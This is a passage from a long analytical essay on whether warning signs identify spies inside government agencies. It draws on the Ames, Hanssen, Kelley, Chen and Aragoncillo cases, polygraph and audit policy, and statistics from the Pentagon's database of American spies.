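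Ames later gave much the same explanation for his own money, saying that his wife came from a rich family. To a colleague, his false explanation would have looked the same as the other employee's true one. An investigator who had just spent a year establishing that one suspicious fortune was inherited had some reason to expect that another was too. This helps explain the investigator's list of innocent explanations in December 1990, though it does not excuse the months in which nobody worked on the Ames inquiry.

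The same investigator's review of another CIA office left ten suspects among 90 employees. None of the ten could be tied to the lost operations. If the office had at most one spy, at least nine of the other 89 employees looked suspicious enough to make the list. That is a false alarm rate of roughly 10%, though the figure is uncertain because the committee did not explain how the investigator chose the ten. It is twice the 5% in the worked example and would halve the predictive value to about 0.8%.

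The gravest error came during the search for a second spy after Ames's arrest. The FBI suspected Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, of warning the KGB about the investigation of Felix Bloch, an American diplomat, but Hanssen had given the warning. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the FBI thought only Kelley could have done it. Kelley's work had led to Bloch's exposure, according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*.

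The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), which does not name Kelley, describes him as an understandable first suspect given what the FBI knew. A long investigation then produced no conclusive evidence, yet the investigators became more certain, partly because of his "ambiguous and sometimes suspicious behavior" and partly because they believed an objective, scientific process had selected him. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that wrongly treated him as an important Russian spy, and asked whether he could be prosecuted. The report did not mention that several senior FBI managers had serious doubts.

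One piece of evidence was a hand-drawn map of a park near Kelley's home, with times marked at various points. According to *Spy Hunt*, a popular history article from Today I Found Out, investigators took it for a schedule of dead drops, the hiding places where spies leave documents and collect money. Kelley was a jogger, and the map recorded his running times. The article also says the lack of other evidence made him seem expert at covering his tracks. If investigators count both evidence and its absence as signs of guilt, no result can clear the suspect, and their test has a likelihood ratio of one.

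The investigation of Kelley lasted four years, as CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* reported. The FBI followed and interrogated him, and he heard that he might face a charge carrying the death penalty, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011). The CIA suspended him for 21 months, according to The Week, and investigators told his daughter, who also worked for the CIA, that her father was a spy. In November 2000, the FBI obtained a recording of the real spy talking to his handler, which cleared Kelley because the voice was Hanssen's.

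An earlier search by James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence until 1974, did wider damage. It harmed or ended the careers of as many as 50 loyal officers and paralysed the agency's Soviet operations, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the FBI Spent Decades Hunting for a Soviet Spy*.

### Foreign ties as a sign

Foreign connections are among the most common signs on official lists, and some employees have far more of them than others. Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born American citizen, worked as a hydrologist at the National Weather Service in Ohio. In 2012 she visited China and met a former classmate who had become a vice-minister of water resources. He asked her how the United States paid for work on its reservoirs. Back at work, she asked an official at the Army Corps of Engineers and used a colleague's password to look for an answer in a restricted database on dams. The official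 reported her.

Agents arrested Chen in October 2014, and prosecutors accused her of taking restricted data and lying to investigators. They dropped all the charges in March 2015, before trial. The Commerce Department, which runs the weather service, fired her anyway. In 2018 an administrative judge ordered the department to reinstate her, and in 2022 the government agreed to pay her about $1.8 million.

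Chen showed two signs on the lists, contact with a foreign official and interest in data that her work did not obviously require. Each seemed to confirm the other independently, but a single favour for an old classmate explained both. Her supporters blamed prejudice against Chinese-born scientists. Motives are hard to establish, but a hydrologist's questions about dams would hardly have alarmed anyone without the link to Beijing.

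Figures on convicted and identified spies are sometimes used to defend suspicion of foreign-born employees. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, counted 1,485 identified spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019. He put the yearly chance that a foreign-born person would commit espionage or a related crime and be identified at about 1 in 2.2 million, against 1 in 13.1 million for people born in the United States. The rate is about six times as high for the foreign-born, but close to zero in both groups.

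Even the sixfold difference is a doubtful measure of spying. People who broke arms-export laws, including some who sold weapons to drug cartels, make up about two-thirds of the cases in Nowrasteh's database in which the government was the victim. The database also contains only people the authorities identified. If investigators look harder at employees born abroad, they will find more offenders among them, and the figures will then seem to justify the extra scrutiny. The rates also describe the general population, so they are little help in judging people who have already passed a background check.

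### Knowing how the story ends

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known historical events. Those he told about a particular outcome judged it more likely than people who read the same account without an ending, even when he asked them to ignore the outcome.

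People who review a case after an arrest already know that the employee was a spy. When the joint CIA and FBI team interviewed Ames in November 1991, he mentioned twice that he had once left a safe unlocked, and that it had held case histories and the combinations of other safes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that "in retrospect" he appeared to be offering an alternative explanation for the losses. He may have been, but a loyal officer who felt guilty about leaving a safe unlocked might also have mentioned it twice, and no reviewer would have had reason to write about him.

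A fair test would compare the spy's file with the files of similar colleagues. In the hunt for Ames, the team built a detailed chronology of his career and searched the CIA's operational records for his contacts, but it did neither for any other suspect. His bank deposits matched his meetings so closely that coincidence is a poor explanation. For weaker signs, such as foreign travel or late paperwork, the missing comparison matters a great deal, because nobody can tell how many of the other 28 priority suspects would have looked just as bad if the team had investigated them the same way.

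Investigators can make the same error before an arrest. In Kelley's case, they had already decided he was a spy, and they took a jogging map as evidence of it.

### A check instead of an accusation

Defenders of warning signs reasonably reply that a sign need only justify a cheap and discreet check. In the worked example, the sign flags about 5% of the workforce, and that group includes 80% of the spies. Checking 152 people is far easier than checking 3,000, and a one-in-63 chance that a flagged employee is a spy is worth some effort when a single spy can get ten people killed.

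The National Research Council similarly argued that if agencies insisted on polygraph screening, they should treat a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation, never as grounds for acting against an employee. Doctors likewise give many women mammograms but only a few biopsies. Suppose a follow-up check identifies 95% of spies and wrongly implicates only 1% of innocent people. Applied to the 152, it would leave about 2 spies and 1 or 2 innocent employees, which would make the results worth acting on.

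The reply depends on having a second test that is much better than the first. The panel knew of no such test to follow the polygraph. Unexplained wealth can be checked because money leaves records, and the innocent employee of 1988 could prove where the money had come from. Drunkenness and resentment are harder to check, because an investigator who looks further into a colleague's drinking will mostly learn more about the drinking, not about whether the colleague is a spy.

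Checks also have to be quick, and the one in 1988 took a year. At that pace, one investigator would need 150 years to clear 150 innocent employees. Spending one day on each employee's property and court records would reduce that to about eight months. A large employer could manage this, but such a short check would often be inconclusive, as the search for Ames's mortgage was.

Keeping an inquiry secret makes it more expensive. The quickest way to learn about an inheritance is to ask, but the CIA avoided asking Ames directly because it feared alerting him. Ames told the CIA Inspector General's team that questions about his spending would not have greatly alarmed him, since he had prepared his answer. Asking openly therefore costs little, but a careful spy can easily get past the question. A secret inquiry has to go through banks and foreign records.

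The hardest promise to keep is that a check will have no consequences. The employee of 1988 explained the money and lost access anyway. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, some for years. A commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, found that the effect on morale was "devastating". Under American clearance rules, any remaining doubt counts against the employee, so a check that ends without an answer is likely to do harm.

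After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's national security division asked for random polygraph tests, but the bureau's most senior officials refused. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that they did so largely because of false positives, and FBI sources in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Polygraph Policy at Issue in Spy Case* also mentioned expense and morale. Hanssen's arrest led the FBI to reverse the policy, and by June 2003 the bureau said that it was testing staff at random.

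The National Research Council doubted that the refusal let Hanssen escape. Three tests over 15 years of spying would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage, and if he had failed one, so would a large group of innocent colleagues. Testing might still have deterred him. Ames said that he might never have started spying in April 1985 if he had known that he would face a polygraph the following year. This supports using tests that employees fear, but it doesn't show that the tests can identify spies.

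The Energy Department eventually narrowed its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms and the cost of investigating them, but a failed test is no more likely to indicate a spy unless the smaller group contains a higher proportion of spies.

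Employers can also go too far in discounting weak signs. HSToday described an inspector general's finding that the FBI had let some employees who could not pass several polygraph tests keep access to highly sensitive information, without the risk assessments that its policy required. A failed test is weak evidence that someone is a spy, but it was enough to require a check under that policy.

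## The view that records of access tell more than character

A third view puts less weight on spies' character and more on what they have to do. Spies differ in their drinking habits and finances, but all of them need access to secrets, and most have to copy the material and take it out of the building. People who hold this view want employers to log who opens, copies and removes sensitive material, to read the logs routinely, and to let employees see only what their jobs require.

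Two official inquiries into the Hanssen case came close to this position. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by William Webster's commission, recommended defence in depth, which means several modest barriers instead of one large one. It compared this to building a ten-foot fence, locking the doors and buying a safe, rather than spending everything on a thirty-foot wall. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, concluded that the FBI had relied on its employees' loyalty and needed a programme based on deterrence and detection.

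Computer scientists had proposed both parts of the idea much earlier. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that every computer user should have only the privileges needed for the job, a principle they called least privilege. In 1987 Dorothy Denning proposed software that would search a computer's audit records, the logs of who did what, for unusual patterns.

Access records have advantages over judgements of character. A computer logs a search whether or not colleagues like the person who made it, and nobody has to inform on a friend. Limits on access also reduce what a spy can steal, even if nobody suspects them. If a secret leaks, investigators can use good records to draw up a short list of people who could have leaked it, like the 40 in the earlier example.

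In late 1986 the FBI learned that Moscow had arrested Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two KGB officers who were the bureau's most important Soviet sources. A six-person task force tried to list the FBI employees who had known about them, but document controls were too poor. The task force therefore investigated nobody, and in September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. Hanssen had named both men to the KGB in October 1985, confirming what Aldrich Ames had told it that June.

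### What colleagues saw of Hanssen

Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976, after working as an accountant and for the Chicago police, and spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence. In November 1979 he volunteered to spy for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He stopped in the spring of 1981, after his wife Bonnie found him in their basement reading a message from the GRU. He volunteered to the KGB in October 1985, broke off contact in December 1991, and resumed spying in 1999.

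According to Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* (2001), the FBI's sworn case for arresting Hanssen, he gave Moscow more than 6,000 pages of documents and received over $600,000 in cash and diamonds. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that he betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom the Soviets executed.

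To his colleagues, Robert Hanssen looked like the opposite of a spy. He had six children, went to mass every day and belonged to Opus Dei, a conservative Catholic organisation. He was outspokenly anti-Communist. He had no problem with drink, drugs or gambling, and he didn't spend conspicuously. People did find him odd, and one supervisor called him the "strangest person" he had worked with at the FBI and thought him rigid, dour and a religious zealot. But none of this suggested sympathy for Moscow.

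Hanssen's colleagues also had no suspicious friendship to notice, because he concealed his name from the KGB and dealt with it almost entirely at a distance. The affidavit describes 27 letters, two telephone calls, and 55 packages that he or the KGB left at hidden sites. Ames, by contrast, had lunched with his Soviet contacts with the knowledge of two agencies.

Hanssen did approach one GRU officer in person, in July 1993, in the garage of the block of flats where the officer lived. He said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB, and offered a package of secrets. The officer refused it, and the Russian government protested to Washington, apparently believing that the FBI had sent him. The FBI opened an investigation but failed to identify Hanssen, although he had asked other FBI employees to run computer searches on the officer.

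### What he did with files and computers

Hanssen's use of secret material was unusual from the start. While he still worked on a criminal squad in New York, he spent hours in the closed file room reading about Soviet espionage. Nobody restricted entry or tracked who was there, and he identified some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources. He moved to counterintelligence in March 1979, so he did this reading at least eight months before he first offered to spy. It was therefore not a sign that he was already spying. An innocent agent who wanted to move to counterintelligence might have done the same, and locking the file room would have prevented the reading in either case.

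In 1987 he returned to the Soviet Analytical Unit at headquarters, a job he later called "overwhelmingly attractive" because it gave him broad access. Soon afterwards he revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was questioning. His colleagues decided they could not trust him with the most sensitive material and tried informally to keep it from him. An FBI supervisor heard about the breach, but nobody documented it or took formal action.

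In 1992 Hanssen, by then the head of a unit, broke into the hard drives of colleagues and supervisors and read highly sensitive files on Soviet counterintelligence. He grew nervous and reported the break-in himself, claiming he had exposed a weakness in the FBI's computer security. Managers accepted this. Five years later FBI interviewers asked Earl Pitts, another agent who had spied for Moscow, whether he knew of any other spies. Pitts said he knew of none for certain but had heard that Hanssen had hacked into an FBI computer. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs reported that the bureau did not pursue the remark because it already knew about the hacking.

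From 1995 Hanssen was the FBI's representative at the State Department's Office of Foreign Missions. The work took a few hours a day at most, and in six years nobody supervised him or wrote a performance evaluation. The FBI gave him a computer connected to its Automated Case Support system (ACS), the main database for its investigations. When technicians found password-breaking software on that computer, he said he had needed an administrator's password to connect a colour printer. The technicians documented the incident and referred it to the FBI's security programmes manager, but no record of it went into Hanssen's personnel or security file.

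Robert Hanssen made thousands of improper searches on the FBI's Automated Case Support system. He looked for his own name in several spellings, his home address, the code names of espionage investigations, and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. In the spring of 1999 he found the FBI's search for a Russian spy. He was the spy, but the FBI was pursuing an innocent CIA officer, whose name he learned within a day. He also worked out from the files that the FBI had removed surveillance devices from the officer's home, and he inferred that it might soon look elsewhere.

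The FBI's Automated Case Support system could record Robert Hanssen's searches for his own address and drop sites, and Justice Department rules required the bureau to have an audit function. In practice, the FBI examined an employee's records only after someone made an allegation. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have marked Hanssen as someone worth investigating, and that he would have struggled to explain the searches.

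An audit of Robert Hanssen's computer searches would probably have flagged the search for his own address, which a computer could have compared with his personnel record. It is less clear that his searches for drop sites would have stood out, because an auditor who did not know he was a spy would have seen only searches for places in northern Virginia. Searching for the word "espionage" was also unremarkable for someone in counterintelligence. Hanssen looked up members of the Clinton family more than twenty times, which was improper but could have been nosiness. The Inspector General's published summary does not estimate how many innocent employees searched for themselves, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio. Because Hanssen had already talked his way out of two computer breaches, an audit would have helped only if its reader was willing to disbelieve him.

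### The signs outside the logs

There were signs of Hanssen's extra money, but few were visible at the office. In August 1990 his brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife, Bonnie, had found $5,000 of unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. Wauck reported this and other suspicious incidents to a supervisor in the FBI's Chicago office, who dismissed his concerns. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently, but the Inspector General's investigators believed Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. The FBI had no standard procedure for handling such reports and no office responsible for collecting them.

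Hanssen hid cash at home in a gym bag, which at times held up to $100,000. He put much of the rest into a savings account under his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. He spent some of the money on ordinary family expenses such as a house extension and private schools. He also bought a Mercedes for a stripper, Priscilla Sue Galey, and paid for her to join him on an official trip to Hong Kong. He explained his spending with invented stories about family wealth and successful investments, much as Ames had invented rich in-laws.

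By 1999 he was in debt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Diamonds Are a Spy's Best Friend*, he earned $114,000 a year but had large credit card balances, car and bank loans, and school and college bills. His mother had given him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s, then told him in 1997 that she was running out of money. He decided to get about $100,000 from the Russians, and they paid him half of it that August. Over his career he showed both financial signs on the official lists: unexplained money while the KGB was paying him, and heavy debt before he returned to spying.

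The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen's background only once in 25 years, in 1996. One person interviewed said the wealthy family of his wife, Bonnie, was helping the couple, while another said Hanssen had money troubles. A supervisor said he was in the "doghouse" with a senior official over something involving a foreign intelligence service. Someone else mentioned his friendship with a Soviet defector. Nobody followed up any of these remarks. The main investigators did not have his credit reports or personnel file, and a separate security interview with Hanssen did not cover his finances or foreign contacts. The FBI later admitted it had left several "red flags" unresolved.

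### Would financial disclosure have stopped him?

Hanssen told the Inspector General's investigators that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other security measure. He told the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs that only a complete investigation of his finances and bank deposits could have exposed him. The FBI never asked him to fill in a detailed disclosure form. An executive order issued after the Ames case provided for such forms, but in 2002 the commission found that the FBI still required them only from senior staff.

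The commission's model was the CIA, whose employees report their finances every year, mostly by computer. If the figures pass certain thresholds, analysts look for mistakes and innocent explanations, then interview the employee if they can't find any. The Inspector General recommended a similar annual programme for FBI staff with access to sensitive information. It would cover all accounts held by employees and their immediate families, and check for extraordinary debt as well as unexplained cash.

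Hanssen could easily have got around a financial disclosure form alone by leaving out the savings account or keeping all the cash in the gym bag. But a false form is evidence of a crime, and he would have had to worry that someone would compare it with his bank records. Disclosure might also have revealed his debts before he went back to the Russians in 1999. He told the commission that he would have used the FBI's counselling service for money problems if he had been sure it was confidential.

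These statements may be unreliable. Hanssen was describing how he might have acted years earlier, and investigators did not believe everything he told them. They doubted his claim that guilt had made him stop in 1991, since the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew about a new hunt for spies. They also thought he spied partly out of low self-esteem and a lifelong fascination with espionage, which a financial form would not have changed. Still, he banked the cash in his own name, which suggests he did not expect anyone to look.

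### How the FBI identified him

The FBI identified Hanssen through a source with access to his file in Moscow. The historian Thomas Boghardt put the price at $7 million in LAist's interview *Robert Hanssen a Brief History*. The file did not name Hanssen, because the Russians didn't know his name, but it included a recording of a 1986 telephone call and a piece of a plastic bag he had used for a package. FBI technicians found two fingerprints on the plastic and matched them to his personnel record, according to Time's *The FBI Spy*.

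BBC's *Robert Hanssen* recounts that the bureau then created a job for him at headquarters so that it could watch him while it gathered evidence for a conviction. Agents arrested him on 18 February 2001, after he left a package for the Russians. The affidavit cites his searches on ACS and the match between his job assignments and the secrets the Russians received. Records of access therefore helped prove the case against him. They had not started it, but they might have if anyone had been reading them.

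### What the FBI changed

The Webster commission found that FBI employees saw security as a hindrance to their work and careers. In August 2001 only 174 people, 0.64% of the staff, worked on security programmes. The commission wanted a single office of security reporting to the director, regular audits, and much tighter enforcement of the rule that employees see only what they need to know. The Inspector General added 21 recommendations the following year, including immediate alerts when someone tried to open a sensitive case without permission and audits to detect employees checking whether they were under investigation.

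Progress was slow. In July 2003 the FBI told the Inspector General that it would not make sense to improve the security of ACS, because a replacement would start to arrive that December. It abandoned that replacement in January 2005, and in 2007 it planned to finish another by December 2009. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) found that the bureau had made significant progress on most of the recommendations but had not fully carried out some of the most important ones. Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest* reported that the bureau promised to finish the work but gave no timetable.

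A second case shows that an audit function helps only if someone uses it. Leandro Aragoncillo was an FBI intelligence analyst in New Jersey who passed documents to current and former officials in the Philippines. On 5 November 2004 a colleague saw on his screen that he had searched ACS for "Philippines" and "corruption", which had nothing to do with his group's work on terrorism. She reported it that day and mentioned the Hanssen case. The security officer doubted that anything was wrong, because anyone walking past could see Aragoncillo's screen. The officer told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that he had never considered an audit.

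In March 2005 immigration officials contacted Aragoncillo's office about his involvement in an associate's case. The security officer helped write the report to headquarters but did not connect the matter with the searches until June. The FBI did not audit Aragoncillo's use of ACS until July, about eight months after the colleague's report. Agents arrested him in September. He had downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines, 37 of them classified Secret, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. He had passed a polygraph before joining the FBI, so in his case the access records were the better evidence.

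### The spy who takes only what the job allows

The main objection is that spies who steal material they handle in their normal work leave no unusual record. According to the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, Hanssen usually collected documents that crossed his desk or information that came up in conversation, and before one exchange he took the first thing he could find. Even on the FBI's Automated Case Support system (ACS), he used the ordinary access rights of a headquarters supervisor.

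The timing of Hanssen's spying strengthens the objection. He did his greatest damage between 1985 and 1991, largely with material from his own jobs, and the FBI did not introduce ACS until 1995. A search for unusual computer use would have worked best against his last period of spying and much less well against his most damaging one. Counting documents would have helped in the earlier years, when he removed originals of numbered Top Secret papers. But it would not have caught everything, since he once took a volume about the response to a nuclear attack, photographed it in the back of his car and returned it. The commission itself admitted that theft by employees entitled to read the material is hard to prevent "short of invasive searches".

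Limits on access partly answer the objection, because they reduce what an employee's job allows them to see. The FBI gave all its employees a Top Secret clearance, so the clearance did not distinguish between them. ACS, the FBI's computerised case system, did let agents restrict their cases. For some of the most sensitive cases, it would hide the case from unauthorised users and alert the agent in charge if one tried to access it. But many agents, particularly at headquarters, did not know they could restrict cases. About 500 of the documents Hanssen opened should have had tighter restrictions.

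The best evidence that limiting access works even without a suspect comes from the FBI's New York office. When the office tested the FBI's computerized case file system (ACS) in 1995, an intern with ordinary access got into several restricted files in an afternoon. New York's intelligence agents then generally refused to put some national security information into the system, against FBI policy. Hanssen betrayed more than fifty of the FBI's human sources and potential recruits, but endangered only two of those run from New York. Both were exposed because New York had sent paper documents about them to other offices, which entered the documents into ACS. The comparison is rough, because the Webster commission did not say how many sources each office had. Still, it is hard to see how Hanssen, working from his desk at the State Department, could have found files that were never in the system.

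New York's caution meant that other investigators could not find those files either. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, agents complained that restrictions were keeping them from relevant cases. On 10 October the FBI removed the automatic restrictions from 19 categories of case, giving staff less than a day to ask for exceptions. The Webster commission accepted that the decision might be defensible, but criticised senior managers for making it essentially without consulting the bureau's security staff.

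Monitoring also changes the behaviour it is meant to detect. Hanssen told the commission that he probably wouldn't have made the searches he did if the FBI had been watching computer use. An employer that announces its audits should expect fewer spies to search for their own names, so it will catch a smaller share of them that way. But a spy who stops making searches like Hanssen's will find it harder to get at other people's secrets and to check whether investigators are getting close.

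The table covers the same four signs as the one for Ames.

| Sign | Present | Noticed | Recorded | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes: large cash deposits, later heavy debt | Partly: by his wife and brother-in-law in 1990, and by a person interviewed in 1996 | Not centrally in 1990; contradictory remarks in the 1996 reinvestigation | No |
| Contacts | Rarely visible: letters and hidden packages, apart from the approach in 1993 | The Russians protested about the 1993 approach, but nobody connected it with him | Yes, as a case about an unknown person | The FBI investigated but did not identify him |
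| Access | Yes: files outside his job, break-ins and thousands of improper searches | Partly: colleagues and technicians knew of some breaches, but nobody noticed the searches | Searches in the ACS logs; no breach in his personnel or security file | Only informal limits by colleagues in the late 1980s |
| Conduct | No drinking, drug or gambling problem, but repeated careless talk about secrets | Yes, by colleagues and subordinates | No | No formal action over the careless talk |

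## How often known spies showed the signs

Aldrich Ames spent his money in front of his colleagues, while Robert Hanssen kept much of his in a gym bag and a savings account. Two cases cannot show which habit is more common. People who think institutions ignore visible warnings assume that most spies give some.

The best public evidence comes from a database of Americans who spied against their own country, maintained by the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Pentagon research body. Its researchers have published four reports on the database. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) analysed 117 people. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*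 (Herbig, 2017) covered 209.

### Who is in the database

The researchers include anyone convicted of espionage, or of attempting or conspiring to commit it. They also include people who were not convicted of these crimes despite clear evidence, because they defected, died, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser crime. They later added unregistered agents of foreign governments if there was evidence that these agents had gathered information to pass on. In 1992 the researchers left out people who had kept classified papers without any sign that they meant to spy.

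Over the years, several coders followed a detailed codebook and used press reports, biographies and published case histories to record items such as whether the person had relatives abroad (yes, no or unknown). These sources contain little information on the facts most relevant to warning signs. Wood and Wiskoff had the least confidence in four items, three of which correspond to official warning signs: alcohol and drug use, foreign relatives, and payment.

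Many people in the database are also not the employees a reporting programme is meant to watch. Of the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later, 29 had no security clearance at the time, and 20 had jobs with no apparent connection to espionage, such as taekwondo instructor, truck driver and pizza parlour clerk. Colleagues in jobs like these might never see a secret document. Some of these spies relied on an accomplice who had a clearance, and others passed unclassified information, for instance about immigrant communities.

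### How they began and what they earned

Herbig divides the 209 into three cohorts by the year in which they began spying.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 | 15 | 16 |
| Recruited by a friend or relative | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Received no payment, where the researchers could tell | 19 of 54 | 41 of 68 | 34 of 50 |
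| Received $10,000 or more | 25 | 13 | 12 |
| Money among their motives | 41 | 58 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties among their motives | 17 | 18 | 30 |
| Grievance among their motives | 17 | 22 | 20 |

Of the 66 people in the latest cohort whose route is on record, about 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. A foreign service recruited 16 of them, so only about one case in four fits the classic story of an intelligence officer who finds an employee and wins them over. Friends or relatives brought in another 11. Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading specialist on Cuba, entered Cuban service through Marta Velazquez, a friend from graduate school whose contact with her would have looked ordinary to a colleague.

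Money was among the motives of 37 of the 67 people in the 2017 report's latest cohort, or 55%, and was the only or main motive for 25. Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, played a part for 30 people, or 45%. The report's summary gives lower figures, 28% for money and 22% for divided loyalties, because its percentages are shares of all the motives that the coders recorded, and most people in the cohort had more than one. By that measure, money accounted for 41% and 45% in the earlier two cohorts. Money is a somewhat less common motive than in the 1980s, when it figured in more than three-quarters of cases, but it is still the most common one.

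Spies who want money do not always get it. The same summary reports that 34 of the 50 people in the latest cohort with payment information (68%) received nothing. Many of them never had a chance to earn any money. Across all three cohorts, 94 people received nothing. The authorities caught 46 of them before they could hand anything over, and about 24 others acted out of conviction and did not ask to be paid. Excluding the 46 caught early, about 60% of the spies with payment information received something.

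The sums were often too small to change how anyone lived. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who later returned to a Pentagon job, wrote 30 papers for a Chinese contact between 1997 and 2008, at $800 to $1,500 each. That is at most $45,000 over 11 years. Half of the latest cohort also had little opportunity to make a large purchase, such as a house, because they either failed to pass any information or spied for less than a year.

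Herbig found reports that 44 of the 209, or 21%, showed unexplained affluence while they were spying. Fifty people are known to have received $10,000 or more. The report does not give the overlap between the two groups, but the numbers suggest that visible wealth may be fairly common among well-paid spies and rare among the rest. Ames was well paid, so what reviewers learned from his Jaguar applies to well-paid spies.

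The earlier example assumed a sign that 80% of spies and 5% of innocent employees show, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16. If unexplained wealth has a hit rate of 21% and the same false alarm rate, its likelihood ratio is only about 4. Its absence would lower the odds that an employee is a spy by only about a sixth. An employer can reasonably look into unexplained wealth that it happens to notice, but the absence of such wealth is very weak evidence that it employs no spies.

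Even these figures have changed as new cases came to light. In 2008 Herbig reported that 81% of spies who began after 1990 were unpaid, and could find no one who had begun since 2000 and received money. The later report includes Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who began in 2007. A hidden camera in a rental car filmed an agent for China tucking folded banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket.

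### The record for each sign

The next table gives the share of known spies for whom the researchers found evidence of each sign. The first six rows cover all 209 people, and the seventh covers 37 who began spying between 1990 and 2007. The last two rows give figures for the three cohorts of the 2008 report, in order.

| Sign | Share of known spies |
|---|---|
| Trouble with debt before spying | 33% |
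| Grievance among the motives | 28% |
| Unexplained affluence while spying | 21% |
| Radically changed behaviour before or during spying | 14% |
| Financial irresponsibility before spying | 11% |
| Marital problems before spying | 10% |
| Relatives or close friends abroad | 58% |
| Alcohol abuse | 30%, 24%, 8% |
| Misuse of drugs | 15%, 41%, 3% |

Most of the first six percentages are probably too low, because the researchers divided by all 209 people, including those for whom their sources had no information about the sign. A reporter, for example, has little reason to mention an obscure spy's arguments with his wife.

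Debt is the sign whose frequency changed least over time. In the 2008 report, about a third of the spies in each cohort turned to espionage partly because of debts, even though motives, customers and technology changed over the six decades covered. As far as anyone could tell, debts played no part in the decisions of the rest.

The share of spies with foreign ties has changed more than any other sign. Between the early Cold War and 2007, the share of new spies who were naturalised citizens rose from about 20% to 35%, and half of the latest group had foreign business or professional connections. Herbig and Wiskoff also found that foreign intelligence services had recruited two-fifths of the spies with foreign attachments, against 6% of those without. This partly supports the official concern that recruiters work through relatives and contacts abroad, though it compares spies only with other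 spies.

The one comparison with the public concerns naturalised citizens, who made up 17% of the spies and 3.8% of the American population in 2000. Their share of the spies was about 4.5 times their share of the population, but the population includes children and pensioners, and agencies that need linguists and regional experts may employ a far higher proportion of naturalised citizens than the country as a whole has.

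A spy can report a foreign contact and still disguise who it is. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor in Hawaii, began an affair with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information. He reported the contact, but under a masculine version of her name, so a security officer would have found a completed form. Spies often met the recipients of their information in person, and such meetings account for 44 of the 77 recorded methods of transmission in the latest cohort. There was therefore often contact that someone could have seen, but the counts do not measure how many colleagues had a chance to see it.

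Drinking is now rarely mentioned in the files. The 8% in the table is three people out of 37. The fall may be real, since the latest spies were older and better educated than those of the 1980s, who included many young servicemen. It may also reflect what journalists chose to report. Either way, an employer that relied on heavy drinking to identify spies would have missed at least two-thirds of them in every period for which the researchers found figures.

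The 28% for grievance measures something slightly different from the other entries, because the coders recorded resentment as a reason for spying rather than as behaviour in the office. Some complained loudly, and others must have kept their resentment to themselves. Grievance was the only or main motive for 27 of the 209, and 16 of those 27 also had other motives, such as money or thrills.

Personal crises are harder to count because the definitions vary. Herbig and Wiskoff found that in a quarter of cases, the spy had been through a crisis such as a divorce, a death or a failed love affair in the months before spying. The 2008 report gives a higher figure of 57 of 173 people, or 33%, within six to eight months before the spying began. The 2017 report separates such background problems from triggers, the events that seem to have prompted the spying. It lists 16 immediate financial crises,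 16 conflicts at work or with another person, five separations and two threats to the spy or a relative. These triggers account for at most 39 people, or 19%.

Some of the background events were happy. Eleven people had recently married or become engaged, and ten had a new partner. A list of possible warning signs that includes marriage, divorce, affairs, bereavement and moving house will also fit a large share of the staff in any office in any year.

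The count of crises and signs leaves out unusual searching, copying and printing. This is a serious gap, because the third view of the warning signs rests on access records. The report does show cases that such records would miss. Of the 62 people without a clearance when they began, 21 had an accomplice with access and ten relied on memory. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst who spied for Cuba for three decades with his wife Gwendolyn and took no money, had access but usually memorised material or took notes. He occasionally took a document home and returned it the next morning. A log might have recorded which files he opened, but reading them was his job.

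### The claim that 80% showed reportable behaviour

Defenders of reporting programmes often say that about 80% of spies displayed behaviour that somebody could have reported. The figure appears to come from Herbig and Wiskoff, who found that 80% of the 150 spies they studied showed at least one condition or behaviour of security concern under the federal guidelines for granting clearances. The 1992 study that preceded theirs reported only that "many" spies breached the minimum security standards.

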